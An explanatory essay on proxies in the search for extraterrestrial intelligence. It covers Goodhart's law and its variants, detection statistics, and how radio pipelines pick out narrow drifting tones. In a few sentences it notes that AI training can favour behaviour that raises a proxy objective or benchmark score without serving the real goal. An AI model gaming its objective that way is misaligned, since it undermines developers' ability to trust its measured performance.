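# Goodhart's law and the search for signals of intelligence

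## What a search for intelligence has to assume

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find out whether anyone else in the universe has developed technology, mostly by looking for signs of it from Earth. Astronomers have pursued it since 1960, chiefly with radio telescopes. A telescope records the strength of radio waves or light at a given frequency, direction and time, so it cannot measure intelligence directly. Jill Tarter, who directed SETI research at the SETI Institute in California for 35 years, wants to drop the name for this reason. She told a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that scientists cannot define intelligence and have no idea how to detect it from far away. Live Science's *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name, SETI Pioneer Says* quotes her as saying, "We use technology as a proxy for intelligence."

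The *target* is what a searcher wants to find, in this case intelligent life beyond Earth. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the target. SETI's usual proxy is the *technosignature*, any remotely observable sign of technology, such as a radio transmission or an industrial gas in a planet's atmosphere. The software that sorts telescope data needs a more precise instruction than "a sign of technology", so each search also needs a *detection criterion*, a rule for deciding which data count as a possible signal. The criterion is also a proxy, one step further from the target.

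Gerrard and Sheikh (2026), in *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point*, describe a search with the Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in northern California. They look for signals that occupy a very narrow band of frequencies, drift in frequency over time, and appear much brighter in the target direction than in a nearby one. The narrow band suggests a transmitter, the drift and position suggest that it is far away, and a faraway transmitter suggests that somebody intelligent built it. Any of these inferences could fail on its own. Gerrard and Sheikh pointed the dishes directly opposite the Sun because an observer there would see Earth cross the face of the Sun and might pick that moment to send a message. This choice assumes an observer who hunts for planets the way humans do and expects humans to work out when and where to look.

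Each of these choices relies on the human example because humans are the only technological species anyone has been able to study. Astrobiologists call this the N=1 problem. In its report on a 2018 technosignatures workshop, NASA (2018) described the resulting procedure, which is to take a kind of technosignature that life on Earth suggests and design a search for it. In *Life, the Universe, and SETI in a Nutshell*, Tarter (2004) defined intelligence, for the purposes of SETI, as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters", a definition that excludes everyone alive in 1800. She meant it as an open admission of human bias, which she thought researchers could do nothing about until they found a second example of life.

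Radio and laser searches assume a lot from a single example. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, writes that they assume advanced civilisations exist, want to announce themselves, would do so with mid-twentieth-century Earth technology, and would send something humans could understand. He thinks this combination very unlikely but does not blame researchers for using the tools they have. The second assumption is a little too strong, since a telescope could in principle also pick up leakage, the signals a civilisation broadcasts for its own purposes. But Gerrard and Sheikh expect leakage to be weak and hard to detect, so they look for deliberate beacons.

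In an old joke, a drunkard looks for his key under a street lamp, some distance from where he dropped it, because the light is better there. SETI researchers have told this joke about themselves since at least 1971. *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches* (Haqq-Misra, 2026) traces the modern version to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, who used it in 1964 to criticise behavioural science. Kaplan also partly defended the drunkard, arguing that it can be sensible to start where the light is if a guess is easier to refute there. Haqq-Misra adds that the key may lie within the light and still go unnoticed. If the planet TRAPPIST-1 e had abundant chlorofluorocarbons in its atmosphere, the James Webb Space Telescope could detect them, but no existing or foreseeable observatory could detect a belt of satellites like Earth's around it. Astronomers might therefore find a civilisation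 on that planet or miss it, depending on which proxy they had picked.

### Searches since 1960

The first search was Project Ozma. In 1960 Frank Drake used an 85-foot dish at Green Bank, West Virginia, to observe two Sun-like stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, close to the 21-centimetre wavelength of hydrogen. He found nothing, as Charbonneau (2024) recounts in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, but others soon followed. Tarter counted about 100 searches by 2002. Those then running depended on private money, because the US Congress had ended NASA's funding in 1993. Private money also paid for Breakthrough Listen, which Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* describes as a ten-year, $100 million quest. Grimaldi (2026) counts more than 200 searches in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, and notes that Breakthrough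 Listen alone has explored more of the possible range of signals than all the searches of the preceding fifty years. Nobody has confirmed a detection. In June, Mogensen (2026) reported in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* that one of the latest attempts had also found nothing.

### Finds, misses and false alarms

Suppose a computer goes through telescope data one record at a time and either flags each record or ignores it. Each record either contains a signal from another civilisation or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

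| | Detector flags the record | Detector ignores the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Real signal** | Found | Missed |
| **Anything else** | False alarm | Correctly ignored |

*Recall* is the share of real signals that the detector finds, or found ÷ (found + missed). The *false positive rate* is the share of non-signals that it wrongly flags, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly ignored). Each uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how rare real signals are. But rarity matters a great deal to whoever follows up the flagged records.

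If exactly one record in a million contains a real signal, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% will produce an expected 0.9 true finds and about 1,000 false alarms (999,999 × 0.001). A flagged record therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of being real. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would still leave about 100 false alarms. For half of the flagged records to be real, the rate would have to fall to about one in a million, and a rule that strict will usually reject some real signals as well.

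The counts in Gerrard and Sheikh's survey are more extreme. In the two thirds of observing sessions analysed so far, the software found 168,721,405 narrow, drifting "hits". Ignoring the frequencies with the worst human-made interference left about 75 million, and comparing the two directions left 27 million. From these the software plotted 11,212 for people to look at. The team has labelled 8,473 of the plots and found 25 signals of interest, 14 of them from a single direction in a single session. It has scheduled another look at all ten sky positions involved. If all 25 signals are interference, the process will have wrongly passed only about one hit in seven million, but the astronomers will still have had to use telescope time to recheck false positives.

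A false alarm can look convincing at first. In 2019 a telescope in Australia picked up BLC1, a narrow, drifting signal that lasted several hours and came from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. According to Gunn (2026), in *These two signals are the closest we've come to alien contact*, it had all the hallmarks of a technosignature. But researchers then found it in data from times when the telescope was not pointing at the star, and later found similar signals from other targets and from blank sky, so it was almost certainly interference. A tone from the direction of the red star K2-155 passed the early filters in a search of 33 planetary systems with China's FAST telescope, but it also seems to have come from Earth, according to ECOticias' *Chinese astronomers searched 33 star systems for alien signals* (2026).

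People still have to judge what the software leaves, and they too can err in either direction. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, describe an "alien-of-the-gaps" attitude, which credits every unexplained phenomenon to extraterrestrials and so produces false alarms. The opposite attitude, "nature-of-the-gaps", never credits any phenomenon to them. Someone can always think of another natural mechanism, so a researcher who insists on ruling them all out first will never reach the extraterrestrial explanation, and will have a recall of zero as well as a false positive rate of zero.

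A search can also raise false alarms and miss real signals at the same time. Early in the twentieth century, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed they had detected radio signals from Mars, and Marconi thought he had made out the letter M in Morse code. Djorgovski points out that they were working at frequencies of a few kilohertz, which cannot pass through the Earth's ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that none of them knew about. Everything they heard was therefore a false alarm, and they would have missed any signals that Martians did send at those frequencies.

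### Misses leave no record

Researchers can usually identify a false alarm by pointing the telescope away or looking again the next year, but they have no such check for a missed signal. A signal that fails the criterion stays in the archive among the noise or is discarded with the interference, and a signal at a frequency where nobody was listening is never recorded. The "missed" cell of the table therefore stays blank, and recall cannot be calculated without it. In SETI, the "found" cell is zero. Recall so far is therefore zero if real signals have reached Earth's telescopes and undefined (zero divided by zero) if none have, and the published result is the same in both cases.

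Gerrard and Sheikh's search could have missed real signals in at least two ways. For most of the analysis, they discarded about 14% of their frequency range because of interference, along with any real transmission in that part of the band. They also plot at most 1,000 hits per observation, so in a noisy session no one would see a real signal that ranked 1,001st. These are reasonable compromises, and every large search makes similar ones. NASA acknowledged that software for removing interference inevitably removes some signals that could be technosignatures. It also noted in 2018 that the field had not tested its software by adding artificial signals to the data and counting how many the software found. Such a test measures recall only for the kinds of signal that the testers thought of making.

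Requiring a signal to repeat before confirming it adds to the problem. In August 1977, the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded the "Wow!" signal, a strong, narrowband signal that lasted 72 seconds. Later searches of the same area never found it again. Astronomers have good reason to ask for a repeat, because a one-off event is almost impossible to verify. But Vidal and colleagues observe that humanity sent its own powerful Arecibo message only once, in 1974. A recipient who required a repeat would not have been able to confirm that message.

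Nobody can count the transmissions that searches have missed, but we can work out what a given number of them would imply. Grimaldi starts from two explanations for why searches have detected nothing. Either no transmission has crossed the Earth in the 65 years of searching, or some have and went unnoticed because they came at the wrong wavelength, were too faint, or were recorded but not recognised. If some went unnoticed, more might be arriving now, and Grimaldi asks how many missed transmissions it would take to justify that hope. He supposes that *n* transmissions from anywhere in the Galaxy have gone unnoticed, infers from *n* how often transmissions arise, and calculates the chance that at least one is arriving today from within a telescope's range.

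Under Grimaldi's formula, a 95% chance for long-lasting transmissions requires *n* to be about 3 divided by the fraction of the Galaxy's transmitters within range. If that fraction is one in 100,000, *n* is about 300,000. Only about 100,000 of the Galaxy's roughly ten billion habitable planets would be in range, so the missed transmissions would have to outnumber them. For short-lived transmissions, the required *n* is even higher. Grimaldi concludes that if misses have occurred, the best prospects lie several thousand light-years away, and that even there astronomers should expect only a few detectable sources. He assumes that transmitters are spread through the Galaxy like its stars and appear at a steady rate. His conclusion would be weaker if transmitters were clustered near Earth or had begun appearing much more often very recently.

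### Proxies in other fields

Astronomers, like people in other fields, have to measure one thing because they cannot measure another. The best-known warning about this is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people use it as a goal or a means of control. For example, a call centre may notice that its best staff solve problems quickly, and start to reward short calls. Some staff then hang up before solving the problem, which shortens the average call but makes customers ring back.

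AI developers use proxies both to build systems and to test them. In training, they give a system a *proxy objective*, a quantity that it learns to increase in place of what they want. A video site might want to recommend videos that people will be glad they watched. It can't measure that, so it trains its recommendation system to increase the minutes people spend watching. To find out what a finished system can do, developers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A few hundred programming problems with automatic tests may stand in for skill at software engineering. A high score counts as evidence of that skill, much as a narrow, drifting tone counts as evidence that somebody has built a transmitter.

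## Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but could only do so indirectly, so they set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Economists count money in several ways (cash alone, cash plus bank deposits, and so on), and each central bank tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. Britain began its version of this policy in 1971. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, later called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

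By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted on a blog, that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway. But he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the totals central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant this as a throwaway line, with no deeper theory behind it.

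McIntyre (2000) repeats the usual explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, commercial banks can offer their customers another that serves the same purpose. Money then leaves the total that the central bank tracks, while people go on spending as before. Goodhart adds that officials who have set a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may ignore it when the institutions they regulate manipulate the figures.

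The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, so he arguably made the claim before Goodhart. In the reprinted text, Campbell (2011), he gives what he called two pessimistic laws: the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

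Campbell illustrated both kinds of corruption with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves. Some officers raised the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupted the rate itself. Others made deals with burglars caught in the act. The more unsolved burglaries a burglar confessed to, the lighter the sentence, and many of the confessions were probably false. These deals corrupted the justice system as well as the rate. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

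People usually quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities, which its publisher put online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009). She was following a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin. Her "target" is the number that people aim for, such as a university's rating. In the previous section's terms, that number is the proxy, and the target is the good teaching or research behind it.

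The three wordings cover slightly different cases. Goodhart's covers a relationship between two quantities that is put under pressure for control, whoever applies the pressure. Strathern's covers a measure that has become somebody's goal. If an employer secretly screens applicants by the length of their CVs, no applicant is trying to write a longer CV, so Strathern's wording hardly applies, but the employer is still putting pressure on any relationship between long CVs and good workers. Strathern's "ceases" also suggests total failure, while Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more" allow for degrees. This fits the evidence better, since exam scores still provide some information about pupils whose teachers have taught to the exam.

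None of the three sentences explains how the relationship fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, *G* (the target), but can see only a metric, *M* (the proxy), and who accepts anything for which *M* is at least a threshold *c*. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between *G* and *M* collapse. They warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell first discussed, because neither man stated his law formally.

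### Regressional Goodhart

Anyone who selects for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the target plus random noise:

*M* = *G* + noise

Suppose a company hires people by their score on a test, and the score is ability plus luck on the day. Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2, and ability accounts for half of it, so the best estimate of an applicant's ability is half the score:

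expected ability = score × 1 ÷ (1 + 1)

An applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, luck. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and ability is about 0.71. Among the roughly 8% who score above 2, it falls to about 0.37.

The company is still right to prefer higher scores, since someone who scores 4 has half a point more expected ability than someone who scores 3. But it will be disappointed if it expects the new employee to have an ability of 4. This effect occurs whenever someone selects for high values of an inexact proxy, even if nobody cheats and the test and applicants stay the same. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable, though a better test makes it smaller. If luck had a variance of only 0.25, the applicant who scored 4 would have an expected ability of 3.2.

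Regression may explain part of what Goodhart saw in the 1970s. A central bank that picks the money total with the steadiest record is partly picking the luckiest one, and should expect it to be less steady in future even if nobody reacts to the policy. But regression should only bring the chosen total back towards the others. Goodhart thought it had become less steady than them, so regression cannot fully explain what he saw.

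### Extremal Goodhart

A relationship that holds for ordinary values of the proxy may fail at extreme ones. Suppose doctors have tried a drug at doses of 1, 2 and 3 units, and patients improved by 9, 16 and 21 points. A straight line fits these results almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99, so the doctors use it to predict the benefit of other doses. The actual benefit of a dose *d* is 10*d* − *d*², but the squared term is too small to notice at low doses.

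| Dose | Benefit predicted by the line | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 16 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 21 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 16 |
| 10 | 63.3 | 0 |
| 12 | 75.3 | −24 |

Doctors will do well if they choose among the doses they have tested, but if they consider all doses up to 12 and choose the one with the highest predicted benefit, they will pick the most harmful one. Regression alone would only have made their choice less beneficial than predicted.

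Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. The same rule governs low and high doses, but the doctors learned a simplified version of it from a narrow range. In a *change of regime*, the rule itself differs between regions, so even a perfect understanding of the ordinary range would not help outside it. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An instrument can also cause a change of regime. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, and its readings then stop tracking wind damage in the storms that matter most.

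Extremal Goodhart therefore occurs only when the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at some point and selection is strong enough to reach that point. The need for strong selection makes the effect hard to foresee, because the change would only show up in a range of values that nobody has observed yet.

### Causal Goodhart

Fire produces smoke, and smoke sets off an alarm, so a quiet alarm is normally good evidence that a building is safe. A caretaker who wants a quiet alarm can open the windows to let out the smoke or take out the battery, but neither puts out a fire. Doing either breaks the connection between alarms and fires, whereas a tenant who merely chose the building with the quietest alarm would not weaken it.

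Causal Goodhart occurs only when somebody intervenes in this way and the proxy and the target are connected by something other than a direct path from proxy to target. Manheim and Garrabrant call letting out the smoke an *intermediary intervention*, because smoke lies on the path between the fire and the alarm. Removing the battery is *metric manipulation*, which they illustrate with a teacher who changes pupils' grades.

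They also describe interventions on a *shared cause*. Suppose pupils who do well on one test usually do well on another, partly because some of them are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, pupils differ less in that skill, and a score on one test predicts the score on the other less well. The pupils may still be better off, but the teacher would gain less and less from further training in test-taking.

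The relationship can change even if the regulator misunderstands nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be entirely correct, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind, and the old measurements will no longer apply. A planner who foresaw this could allow for it, so the loss usually depends on ignorance even though the change does not. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore attribute causal failures to mistakes about causes or a lack of foresight.

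### Adversarial Goodhart

Other people may have their own reasons to interfere with the proxy. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, it paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents brought in thousands of tails, and people began to see live rats without tails, which residents had perhaps set free to breed more. Some residents farmed rats. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with this story.

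Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case a *cobra effect*, after a similar but less certain story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India. The regulator rewards people for raising the proxy, and they find a way to do it that the regulator had not considered. Before the bounty, nobody in Hanoi farmed rats, so a dead rat was reasonable evidence that the city had one rat fewer.

An adversary can also exploit a proxy without any reward from the regulator and without altering any scores. Suppose a bank lends only to people with high credit scores, and a broker knows this. The broker looks for clients who will pay a large fee among people whose high scores make them look more reliable than they are, and sends only those clients to the bank. The bank then approves them under its own rule. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *adversarial misalignment*. They think it is the mechanism closest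 to Campbell's law, but not all of Campbell's examples fit it. In Texarkana, schools paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to specific questions on it. This was a cobra effect, because the schools had created the incentive themselves.

Both kinds of adversarial failure require at least one other agent whose goals differ from the regulator's and who knows or can guess what the regulator is measuring. This agent usually causes the failure through one of the other mechanisms. For example, the broker seeks out people whose scores have large errors, which makes the bank's regression problem worse, and the rat farmers manipulated the metric.

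### One mechanism or several?

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four mechanisms, but John and colleagues argue that cases from economics, biology and AI share a single mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. Their paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes commentaries by other researchers along with a reply.

In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a population of peahens choosing mates, or a system in the brain, and the agents need not be conscious. Two conditions together create a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal:

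- The proxy has consequences for the agents, so that those with high scores get paid, survive or spread.
- The system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well.

They suggest that the more complex the system, the less likely it is that whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the goal, though they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. They also observe that raising only the proxy often seems easier than raising both.

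They apply the idea to both companies and animals. The American company Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. A Virginia opossum can give birth to more young than she has teats, and a researcher once watched 18 newborns compete for 13 places. The slow ones die, so speed serves as a rough test of health. But newborn opossums have exceptionally strong forearms, and an infant whose growth has gone into its arms can beat a healthier rival. Unlike the opossums, the typists knew what they were doing, but in both cases it was easier to raise the proxy than to improve what it stood for. An AI training process can likewise favour behaviour that raises the proxy without anyone intending to game it.

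A proxy under pressure to fail will not always fail. For instance, a company whose sales figures stop tracking its profits may go bankrupt, which gives managers a reason to correct the figures first. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when maximising a proxy leaves people worse off, and gives an example with no noise and no cheating. Suppose that value is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, and that limited resources allow only combinations for which 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. Somebody who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, will end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if they started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if they started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

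The damage in Neth's example depends on how much beauty there was to lose. There would be no conflict if beauty counted double and gaining a unit of one good always meant losing a unit of the other, because maximising beauty alone would also maximise total value. The two conditions that John and colleagues give are therefore better for predicting where a proxy will be under pressure to diverge from its goal than for predicting how much harm will result.

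Several commentators questioned whether the account describes a single process. Bartlett objected to equating the selection of actions with the selection of traits. A typist chooses to tap a key because of the pay it will bring, whereas opossums have their forearms because natural selection removed the ancestors that lacked them. If these processes are different, they may share only an outcome and not a mechanism.

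John and colleagues reply that they never meant to equate the two. They claim only a "functional equivalence", which they think is enough to explain why proxies fail in both settings, and they ask where Bartlett would put intermediate cases such as animal decision-making or the immune system. This is a good defence of the modest claim that selection on a proxy tends to spoil it, whatever does the selecting, but it gives less support for applying one field's lessons to another. Typists can react to a new pay scheme the day the company announces it, and may even guess the next one, whereas opossums need generations. John and colleagues also concede in the paper that existing formal models are specific to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a model of the common mechanism would look like.

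Another commentator, Pernu, thought the account was not general enough and proposed using the terms of control systems instead of goals and agents. The authors welcomed the idea but doubted that it would remove the human-sounding terms, since a controller's target state is still a goal.

John and colleagues did revise their scheme in response to a different objection, from Kapeller and co-authors, that a proxy can fail for reasons other than optimisation. In their reply, they distinguish *closed* proxy failure, in which a proxy gets worse because people optimise for it, from *open* proxy failure, in which it was a poor proxy for some other reason. Their original definition covered only closed failure. A psychological test may measure a trait badly because the trait is hard to observe, which would be an open failure. If researchers competing for space in journals drop the difficult checks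 on whether the test works, the failure is closed.

The difference matters in practice because relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. It also affects whether a telescope search that misses a signal counts as a case of Goodhart's law.

### Selection on the proxy

In each of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, something picks items, settings or actions because they score well on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant use "selection" more narrowly, to mean choosing among states without intervening, and say that regressional and extremal failures require only this. But the caretaker who removes the battery also picks an action for its effect on the alarm, and Hanoi's farmers bred rats because the government was selecting for tails.

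*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of a proxy. In the hiring example, luck averages zero across all applicants, but half a point among those who score 1 and 2 points among those who score 4. A company that requires higher scores therefore gets more luck along with the extra ability. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the problem to be especially serious in AI because AI can optimise powerfully. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors in an AI system's objective create the conditions for failure, but that limiting optimisation keeps the risk contained.

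Campbell compared election results with census figures in Chicago. Election results decided who got jobs, money and power, and the public distrusted them even though officials guarded the count with elaborate precautions. The census had few such precautions and people widely trusted it, although it undercounted young Black men. Campbell thought they were right to trust the census more, because until recently nobody had used its figures to make political decisions.

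## Why radio searches look for narrow, drifting tones

SETI's main proxy for intelligence is the *narrowband signal*, a radio tone no more than a few hertz (cycles per second) wide. Nobody on another planet is rewarded for setting off a detector on Earth, so the quality of this proxy depends mostly on the reasons for choosing it. No known natural source produces anything so narrow, and a narrow tone stands out from noise better than a wider signal of the same power. The argument is that a sender who wanted to be found would know both facts and would therefore send a narrow tone.

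### Nature and noise

A cloud of gas in space emits radio waves from huge numbers of atoms or molecules moving at different speeds. Because of the Doppler effect, a telescope receives a slightly higher frequency from those moving towards it than from those moving away. A spread in speed of 300 metres per second, a millionth of the speed of light, widens the emission by a millionth of its frequency. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) gives one part in a million as the narrowest signal that any astrophysical setting can generate, which is 1,420 hertz at 1,420 megahertz (MHz). *On Detecting Interstellar Scintillation in Narrowband Radio SETI* (Brzycki, Siemion and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual minimum at hundreds of hertz.

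Transmitters can produce much narrower signals. Margot has sent more than 85 hours of single-frequency signals from a 70-metre antenna for scientific research, and astronomers have used such signals to detect over 1,000 asteroids by radar since 1990. His search at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) sorts radio waves into channels 3 hertz wide. A tone that fits into one of these channels is hundreds of times narrower than the limit he gives for natural sources, though plasma around the sender's star may widen it.

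Narrow channels also let in less of the noise that the sky and the receiver produce at every frequency. Price, Enriquez and colleagues (2019), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, give a formula for the faintest signal that a telescope can detect. For a signal that fits inside one channel, it implies that

faintest detectable power is proportional to √(channel width ÷ observing time)

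To be detected, a tone in a 3-hertz channel needs only about 1/32 as much power as a signal filling a 3,000-hertz channel. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a sender with a fixed power supply could reach telescopes more than five times as far away by using the narrower signal.

A narrowband signal can carry almost no information, but Margot describes such signals as excellent beacons, a point that Project Cyclops, a NASA design study, had made in 1971. He expects anyone who found one to look nearby for a wider signal that carries a message.

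### What a sender would choose

In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, the physicists Cocconi and Morrison (1959) supposed that a much older civilisation near a Sun-like star had long ago guessed that science would develop near the Sun, and had set up a channel for newcomers to find. Such a sender would want to make the signal as easy as possible to detect. Planetary atmospheres may absorb frequencies below about 1 MHz and above about 30,000 MHz, and visible light or gamma rays would require either very great power or very complicated techniques. That left a wide band of radio frequencies, and searching all of it for a weak signal would have been hard with the receivers of 1959.

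Cocconi and Morrison proposed listening near 1,420 MHz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms emit radio waves. They called it "a unique, objective standard of frequency" that every observer in the universe must know. Astronomers anywhere would want to study hydrogen, so senders could expect them to build sensitive receivers for this frequency early on.

In their 1959 article, Cocconi and Morrison expected pulses, each lasting very roughly a second, which might represent a series of prime numbers, although Brzycki and colleagues credit the article with suggesting a search for continuous narrowband emission. Such pulses would still be narrowband, because the width of a pulse in hertz is roughly one divided by its length in seconds. A one-second pulse is therefore only about a hertz wide.

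The economist Thomas Schelling recognised the argument as an example of a general problem, in which two parties must coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people have to find each other in New York City without having agreed on a time or place. Searching at random is nearly hopeless, but each can go where the other would expect them to, such as a famous landmark at noon. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, reports that an American television programme tried this in 2006 and that the players found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. When Schelling described such solutions in 1960, he cited the hydrogen frequency as one. SETI researchers now call them *Schelling points*, and Gerrard and Sheikh chose the point opposite the Sun by the same reasoning. According to *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017), at least two other groups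 of SETI researchers worked out the strategy, apparently without having heard of Schelling.

The players in New York shared a city, a clock and films set at the Empire State Building, but Wright acknowledges that we can be sure of having very little in common with an alien species. His own proposal shows how hard it is to find something in common. It starts from the units that Max Planck derived from the constants of nature, which Planck thought would keep their meaning even for "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". These units imply a frequency far too high to be useful, so Wright multiplies it repeatedly by another constant, about 1/137, to get a series of frequencies that includes 26.2 gigahertz (GHz) and 190.9 MHz. But physicists who put a factor of 2π in a different place would get a different series, and Wright concedes that many of his choices are arbitrary.

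Guessing the exact frequency matters less than it did in 1959, because the Breakthrough Listen equipment at Green Bank now searches billions of frequencies at once. Astronomers still have to tell the software what kind of signal to look for. A narrow signal is probably a safer guess than any particular frequency, since every receiver has to separate signals from natural emission and noise, whichever frequencies its builders consider special.

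If the guess is right, a cooperative sender makes the proxy better. Hanoi's rat farmers supplied tails without reducing the number of rats, but a sender who wants to be found and works out what astronomers are looking for has good reason to send it. Narrow tones should then be more common among beacons than among radio transmissions in general. Wright does not mention Goodhart's law, but the contrast follows from his view that a beacon should be strong, easy to tell from natural sources and simple to guess.

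None of this helps with leakage, because nobody designs leakage for distant telescopes to detect. Margot also thinks SETI is most likely to succeed if recognisable beacons exist, though he says nobody can assume that they exist or rule it out.

### From telescope to candidate

A *pipeline* is the chain of software steps that turns telescope data into a list of candidates. Margot's team observes with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, and its pipeline is much like the one Price and colleagues used for 1,327 nearby stars. Each step reduces the number of false alarms but can also lose a real signal.

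The software first makes a *spectrogram*, a grid showing how much power arrived at each frequency and time. UCLA's spectrograms each cover 150 seconds and span 1.15 to 1.73 GHz in nearly 200 million 3-hertz channels, so they miss any signal outside that band. Measuring a 3-hertz channel takes about a third of a second of data, so the software blurs any changes faster than that. It then adds the two polarisations, the two directions in which a radio wave can vibrate, and so loses any difference between them.

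A tone's *drift rate* is how fast its received frequency changes, in hertz per second, because the sender and receiver are accelerating relative to each other. The Earth's rotation alone causes a drift of up to about 0.12 hertz per second at 1.1 GHz. A tone that drifts at 1 hertz per second crosses 50 of UCLA's channels in 150 seconds. If the software only added up the power in each channel, the tone's signal-to-noise ratio would fall by a factor of about √50, or 7. So the software assumes a drift rate, shifts each row of the spectrogram to cancel it, adds up the rows, and then tries another rate. UCLA searches up to 8.88 hertz per second in either direction, enough for the spin and orbital motion of most known exoplanets. Price and colleagues searched up to 4 hertz per second, which took about 800 trial rates. This step misses tones that drift faster than the limit and weakens those whose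 drift rate changes during the scan.

The software then keeps only signals above a threshold. UCLA requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, meaning that the signal is ten times the typical random fluctuation. At that threshold, the faintest signal it can detect delivers 1.13 × 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre. The radar at the former Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico looked as bright, from within its beam, as a transmitter radiating 2.2 × 10¹³ watts in all directions. Its reach follows from

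distance = √(power ÷ (4π × faintest detectable signal))

which comes to about 415 light-years. At the centre of the Galaxy, a transmitter would have to be as strong as 4,130 Arecibos.

A search misses any signal fainter than its threshold. With a threshold of 25, the UCLA search could detect a transmitter like Arecibo's only within about 260 light-years, which covers a quarter of the volume of space that a threshold of 10 would. Price and colleagues lowered their threshold from 25 to 10 and got more false positives, partly because some interference was just strong enough to register when the telescope pointed at the star and just too weak when it pointed away. Their software also kept only the strongest signal within about 600 hertz on either side, so it would have ignored a faint tone next to a stronger one.

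UCLA's pipeline drops every signal with zero drift, because a transmitter that is not accelerating relative to the telescope is probably on the ground nearby. A 150-second scan with 3-hertz channels cannot detect a drift slower than about 0.02 hertz per second, so "zero" includes some very slow drifts. Such a filter can remove a large share of hits. About 65% of the 51.71 million hits that Price and colleagues found had zero or nearly zero drift, although they decided not to reject such signals outright. The filter could also remove a distant tone if the accelerations canceled out during the scan, or if the sender had adjusted the frequency so that it arrived steady. A sender could not do this for every telescope on Earth at once, because the drift caused by the Earth's rotation depends on where the telescope is.

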